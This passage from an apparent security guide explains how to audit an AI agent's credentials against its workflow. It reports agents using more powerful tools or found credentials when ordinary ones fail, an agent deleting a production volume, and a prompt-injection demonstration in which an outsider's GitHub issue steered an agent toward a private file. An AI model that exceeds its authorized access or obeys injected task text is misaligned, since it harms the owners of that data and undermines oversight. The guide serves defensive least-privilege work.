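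A reviewer who relied on the failed deletions would have recorded that the personal token couldn't delete services. That error would have been dangerous, since an account-wide token deleted PocketOS's production volume. Before each set of probes, the reviewer should confirm which credential the program is sending and which principal it belongs to. Both of this developer's tokens may have belonged to the same user, in which case a "who am I" request alone wouldn't have shown which one the program was sending.

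### Configuration or observed use

Some security vendors argue that configuration is misleading and that reviewers should focus on what agents do at runtime. For example, *Overpermissioned AI Agents* (Aman A., 2026) states that "Configuration is not reality." The article is from Obsidian Security, which sells runtime monitoring for agents.

The article describes an agent whose settings show read access to one document library in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The agent uses its creator's login, and the creator belongs to a group that can read every SharePoint site in the company. The agent can therefore read personnel records and documents about mergers, although neither appears on its settings page.

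This is a good argument against relying on an agent's settings page, but a weaker one against relying on configuration in general, because the creator's login and group membership are configuration too. A reviewer who checked whose login the agent used and which groups that person belonged to would find the extra access before the agent opened any personnel files.

Logs can't show permissions that an agent hasn't used. Crane made the PocketOS token to manage domains, so a log of its use before April 24 would probably have contained only domain changes. Anyone who treated that log as a list of the token's permissions would have missed volume deletion. Aman A. notes that agents plan and adapt while they run, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next. The article recommends assessing permissions before an agent's behaviour provides evidence of misuse, which is close to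 the position it criticizes.

Policies, simulators and probes help establish what an agent can do, while logs show what it has done. A reviewer assessing the possible damage needs to know what the agent can do. Logs can still help correct the list of permissions, because a successful request that the list doesn't cover proves that the list is incomplete. They also help an administrator judge which permissions they can remove without breaking the agent's normal work.

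### Counting false positives and misses

Suppose a colleague makes a quick list of the release assistant's permissions from its scopes, its role's own policy and the hosts' authorized-key files. The colleague doesn't read other roles' trust policies, the policies on encryption keys or the central SSH directory. The reviewer then tests ten entries, with the owners' permission:

| Permission | Predicted | Tested | Result |
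|---|---|---|---|
| Read merged changes in the company's repository | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Create a branch there | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Add a new workflow file there | Denied | Denied | Correct |
| Read a Drive file unrelated to the release | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Upload a file to `shop-staging` | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Delete a test file from `shop-backups` | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
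| Read a file in `shop-orders` | Allowed | Denied | False positive |
| Assume the role `shop-deploy` | Allowed | Allowed | Correct |
| Assume the role `shop-admin` | Allowed | Denied | False positive |
| Log in to `prod-1` as `deploy` | Denied | Allowed | Miss |

The colleague predicted that the system would allow eight of these operations, and it refused two of them. The system allowed seven in total, and the colleague missed one:

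$$\text{false positives} = \frac{2}{8} = 25\% \qquad \text{misses} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

The reviewer didn't choose the ten tests at random, so these percentages don't give an error rate for the whole list. The choice of tests also determines which errors the reviewer can find. If the reviewer had tested only the eight permissions that the colleague expected to work, they would have found no misses. To find misses, the reviewer has to test operations that the list says the agent can't perform, starting with the ones that would do the most damage.

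The cause of each error may affect other rows too. As well as correcting the wrong rows, the reviewer should check every bucket that uses the same encryption key as `shop-orders` and every host that uses the same central SSH directory as `prod-1`.

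## Comparing permissions with the workflow description

The reviewer now has a tested list of what the release assistant can do. To see how much of that access is unnecessary, they need a list of what the assistant has to do, written in the same terms. They can start from the workflow description, but its four steps leave out some of what the work requires.

### From steps to required permissions

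The reviewer should write down the required permissions before looking at the credentials again, because someone who has just read `s3:*` may start finding reasons to justify it. *AgentCap* (2026), which presents a system for checking an agent's requests, takes a similar precaution. The researchers wrote each policy from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, then froze it before running any agents.

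For each step, the reviewer names the operation and the resource, then asks what has to happen before the step, after it, and when it fails. (AgentCap's policies likewise list the information an agent has to gather before it may change something.) For the release assistant, this gives:

| Step | Clearly required | Hidden needs | What the description doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read merged changes | Read code and pull requests in one repository | List the pull requests and find where the last release ended | Whether to read the issues that a change refers to |
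| Write the release notes | Edit one document | Read the document first, so that earlier notes survive | Whether the notes include usage figures |
| Upload files | Upload to `shop-staging` | Overwrite a file when retrying a failed upload | Whether the upload tool has to list the bucket |
| Restart the service | Restart it on `staging-1` | Find out whether it started again | What to do if it didn't |

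A need that the workflow description leaves out doesn't always require another permission. Permission to upload to S3 already covers overwriting, so retrying an upload requires nothing more. Checking on the service is a separate operation that needs its own permission.

The release engineer has to decide the entries in the last column, and the reviewer shouldn't guess them. For example, the assistant can assume `shop-reports` to collect usage figures, but the workflow description doesn't mention those figures. Either the permission is excess or the description is out of date, and the reviewer can't tell which by comparing the two lists.

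A reviewer who is unsure whether a step needs a permission can run the step without that permission in a test environment. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on agent skills. It generated tasks for each skill, removed one suspicious action at a time, and checked whether the task still succeeded. It counted an action as excessive if the task could succeed without it or if the user's request didn't authorize it. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) had at least one excessive action.

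The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. In one example, a skill analyzes a code repository and sends a report to an outside address. Sending it is fine if the user asked for the report to go there, but not if they asked for a local summary. Similarly, one successful run without a permission doesn't prove that the agent never needs it, since a permission for retrying, for instance, may matter only after a failure.

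A language model can write the list quickly, but somebody has to check it for both missing and excessive permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that tasks needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the excessive permissions but make it leave out more of the necessary ones.

The list should contain operations and resources rather than scopes, since some tasks have no single smallest set of scopes.

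### The assistant's permission gap

Let $P$ be the agent's reachable permissions, $W$ the permissions that the workflow requires, and $U$ the ones that nobody has settled yet. Then:

$$\text{gap} = P \setminus (W \cup U) \qquad \text{shortfall} = W \setminus P$$

The shortfall contains permissions that the agent needs but doesn't have. An entry in $U$ moves to $W$ or to the gap once the release engineer decides.

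| Source of access | Required | Reachable | In the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Read 1 repository | Read 40 repositories, write to 25, administer 3 | Reading 39, and all writing and administering |
| Drive grant | Read and edit 1 document | Read 12,000 files, edit 3,500 | Reading 11,999 and editing 3,499 |
| AWS role, acting directly | Upload to 1 bucket | List, upload to, delete from and reconfigure 4 buckets; read files in 3 | Everything else, except listing `shop-staging`, which is unsettled |
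| `shop-reports` role | Unsettled | Read usage figures | Unsettled |
| `shop-deploy` role | Nothing | Control production data, refund payments, send company email | All of it |
| SSH key | Restart the service on 1 host | Restart it on 6 hosts, run any command on 5, act as root on 1 | Restarting it on 5 hosts, and all other commands |
| Four other CI variables | Nothing | Publish 12 packages, control the test database, read security reports, post in a chat channel | All of it |
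| GitLab job token | Read its own project | Unknown | Unknown |

The table includes the corrections from testing, so it lists the assistant as able to read files in only three of the four buckets. On the evidence so far, the gap between the permissions and the workflow description is at least as large as the table shows. It could be larger, because nobody has checked which other projects accept the job token or searched the six hosts for stored credentials.

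### How the gap arises

Nobody at the company decided that a program for writing release notes should be able to refund payments. Several ordinary decisions led to this.

Providers define scopes for many customers at once, so a scope such as GitHub's `repo` usually allows more than any one task needs. People also create credentials before they know the task, and a broad token saves them from asking for another. Reused credentials carry permissions meant for something else, as with the group's package token and the `ops` account on `prod-2`. An agent that uses a person's login gets all the permissions that person has accumulated over years of different work, such as the lead engineer's access to customers' repositories.

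Excess permissions then tend to stay, because a missing permission causes an error that someone has to fix, while an extra one causes no visible problem until somebody misuses it. In their proposal for lending agents permissions, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held.

### Ranking the excess

The company can't fix everything on the first day, so the reviewer ranks the gap by four properties:

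- whether the permission can lead to further access;
- whether anyone can undo the operation;
- how sensitive the resource is;
- how many resources the permission covers.

The ranking should first consider what further access each permission gives. A permission that leads to others should rank at least as high as the worst of them, so reading the secrets behind `shop-deploy` ranks with deleting the production database. The number of resources a permission covers is most useful for comparing permissions of the same kind. The assistant can read 11,999 unrelated Drive files and has root access to only one unrelated host, but the root access is more urgent.

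| Permission | Further access | Can anyone undo it? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as root on `prod-2` | Any credential stored there | Not reliably | A whole production machine |
| Read the secrets behind `shop-deploy` | Production database, payments and email | The company can change the passwords but can't undo their use | All customer and order data |
| Publish packages | Possibly customers' machines | Not on machines that have already installed them | 12 packages |
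| Delete backups and their older versions | None | No, unless another copy exists | Every backup in `shop-backups` |
| Read and change other companies' code | CI jobs and their secrets, in some repositories | Changes usually, disclosure never | 37 repositories, 22 of them writable |
| Read unrelated Drive files | Any passwords written in them | No | 11,999 files |
| Post in a chat channel | None | Mostly | One channel |

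The order of the middle rows is a judgement, and a company whose customers' contracts forbid sharing code might move the fifth row up.

A simple score can hide such judgements. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting reading as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. By these weights alone, posting a chat message would count three times as much as reading a customer's private code. Their proposal deals with confidentiality separately, and a reviewer who uses the weights must also assess it separately.

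Permissions that look acceptable individually can also be risky in combination. For example, an agent that can read text from outsiders, access private data and send messages out can leak that data.

### Steps the credentials can't perform

All four of the assistant's steps work today. Suppose the release engineer adds a fifth step, to report the number of orders since the last release using the files in `shop-orders`. The assistant's role appears to allow this, but the encryption key's policy doesn't, so the step fails.

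A shortfall, where an agent has too little access for its task, becomes dangerous when the agent can reach another credential that would do the job. The production database contains the same order figures, and the assistant can get the database password. The PocketOS deletion also began when an agent encountered a credential mismatch. The reviewer should find shortfalls before the agent runs into them and grant narrow permissions to cover them.

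Narrowing a credential can also create a shortfall. If the forced command on `staging-1` doesn't print the service's status, the assistant can't tell whether the restart worked. The developer could make the command print the status, which is much safer than giving the assistant a shell.

*Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in restricted environments, calls a task "blocked by design" if the policy forbids something the task requires. To check for this, the researchers replay a known solution under the strictest policy. If that solution fails, they try to write another that complies, because the task may still be possible another way. A reviewer can run a similar check by repeating the steps of the last release with the new credentials in a test environment.

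### How often agents use excess permissions

An agent might have a large permission gap and never use the extra permissions. The best-known test of whether agents use them is ToolPrivBench, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have more privileges than it needs. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks.

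The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, in which it can try again, switch to another ordinary tool or choose a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

The rates ranged from 2.6% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and six of the 11 models exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after one failed attempt in 13 scenarios, and after two failed attempts in 35.

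*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. It also counted agents that used a powerful tool after trying each ordinary tool once. The powerful tool was still unnecessary in these cases, because every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt.

| Model | Original test: before trying all ordinary tools | Rerun: same measure | Rerun: at any point | Rerun: at any point, with instruction and labels |
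|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The original measure therefore understates the problem for some models. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all the ordinary tools first, but eventually used a powerful one in 87.3% of scenarios.

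For the last column, the researchers told the models to prefer the least privilege and labelled each tool with its privilege level. This helped, but most of the models still used powerful tools often. Claude's low rate also came with a low completion rate. Without the instruction or labels, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors, which is a fairly good way for an agent with broad credentials to fail.

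The rerun also gives better evidence that failures cause the behaviour. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked on the first attempt, compared with 70.4% when first attempts failed. This comparison covered only the three smallest models, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such effect. Llama's rate in the main test also fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9% in the rerun, so the figures depend heavily on the setup.

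*FORTIS* (2026) tested how ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose skills and tools from ordinary documentation. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that *FORTIS* also found substantial over-privilege.

Both ToolPrivBench studies used simulated tools and always offered a narrower option. The release assistant has only one GitHub token, so it can't choose a narrower one. The results are more relevant to an agent that can reach another credential when its usual one fails. Outside such benchmarks, agents have also used credentials they came across. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, SecurityWeek reports, a model used a password it found on another organization's system.

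Survey evidence is weaker. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,000 employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half developers. AI agents were accessing unapproved data at 41% of organizations, and 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. A third of the developers who use agents said their company had suffered a security incident or breach involving over-privileged non-human identities. These identities include ordinary scripts and service accounts, so the incidents didn't necessarily involve an agent.

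These are employees' own reports, and 1Password sells tools for managing credentials. Many respondents may also have been guessing, since 71% said they couldn't fully see which agents were using credentials. 1Password's chart compares what agents are allowed to access with what they *can* access. It doesn't measure how much of that extra access agents use, so it doesn't show what Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* says, that agents "touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had signed off on".

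### Closing the gap

There are four main ways to reduce the gap:

| Response | When it fits | For the release assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the access | No step needs it | Take the assistant out of the trust policy for `shop-deploy`, and move the package token to the project that uses it |
| Split the credential | Several programs or jobs share it | Give the assistant its own SSH key and its own AWS role |
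| Narrow the credential | A step needs part of what it allows | Use the single-repository token, the per-file Drive scope and the one-action bucket policy |
| Issue it for one task | The agent needs it only occasionally | Lend the upload credential when a release begins, and let it expire afterwards |

Removing permissions that no listed step needs should come first, because it can't break any of those steps. Issuing a credential for one task limits how long a thief or a confused agent can use it, but until it expires, it still permits everything its scopes and policies allow, so this works best when those are narrowed too.

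Even the narrow credentials allow slightly more than the job needs, and the assistant could still restart the service at the wrong time. The company can probably accept the extra access, and should document that decision.

Another option is to give the agent little access and have a person approve each extra request, but people tend to approve almost everything. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts. The company then built a classifier to make many of these decisions, and it missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

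### Choosing permissions for each task

If an agent's tasks vary, a person or software has to work out the required permissions for each task. In September 2026, Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested whether software could do this from the text of the task.

The test used 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if its department's role allowed it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

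Noyan compared this with giving every agent all 15 permissions, and weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access, and adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%. Most of the remaining 15.6% was access the tasks needed. The paper's averages imply that less than 2 percentage points came from unnecessary permissions.

This also left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they needed. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision should be at least 90%. Precision is roughly the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld needed permissions from only 11% of tasks in the main comparison, but it gave 42% of them at least one unnecessary permission.

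The invented company may also be easier than a real one, because all of its tasks follow from one written policy. Most of the 15 permissions cover an operation without specifying a resource, so "read a database" includes both harmless and confidential data. That permission accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that the trained model granted. Noyan concludes that dividing permissions more finely would now help more than improving the model, which fits the case for listing operations and resources together.

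Further rules banned risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. They added nothing when the model worked. Without the model, they reduced the access of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but also blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the banned pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying such rules when an agent tries to use both permissions, instead of removing one in advance.

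### What scopes can't express

Scopes leave out details such as who receives a message, and *Beyond OAuth* argues that making scopes more specific wouldn't solve this. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need a huge number of scopes to cover every combination of amount and recipient. And no scope written in advance can specify "a quarter of my Citi balance", because nobody knows the amount until the agent checks the balance.

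The paper proposes a system called PAuth, in which the task itself is the authorization:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it.
2. Each service involved uses a language model to translate the text into simple code, and works out from the code which request it should receive.
3. When a service returns a value, such as a balance of $1,200, it signs a record of where the value came from.
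4. The next service checks the signature, does the calculation and accepts a transfer of exactly $300. If the agent asks for $301, the service asks the user first.

In the researchers' tests, PAuth accepted all the requests needed for 100 legitimate tasks. It stopped all 634 altered requests, which changed amounts or recipients, used the wrong tool or ignored a condition. However, PAuth relies on the task being unambiguous and on the user reviewing it carefully before signing. Each service also has to run a language model and have access to the text of the task.

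This system suits some of the release assistant's steps better than others. "Restart the service on `staging-1`" describes one exact request, but for "Write the release notes", no service can predict the text that a model will write. PAuth treats such text as a value that nothing can match, so Google would have to ask the release engineer to approve each edit, and the engineer might soon do so without reading them.

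Both approaches also depend on who writes the task. Noyan warns that the model will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. In Noma's demonstration, a GitHub agent took as its task an issue in which an outsider had requested a private file. A system that derived permissions from that text could have granted the agent access to the file. PAuth relies on the user's signature to prevent this, but the workflow in Noma's demonstration started automatically when someone assigned the issue, so a signature would have helped only if a person had read the request first.
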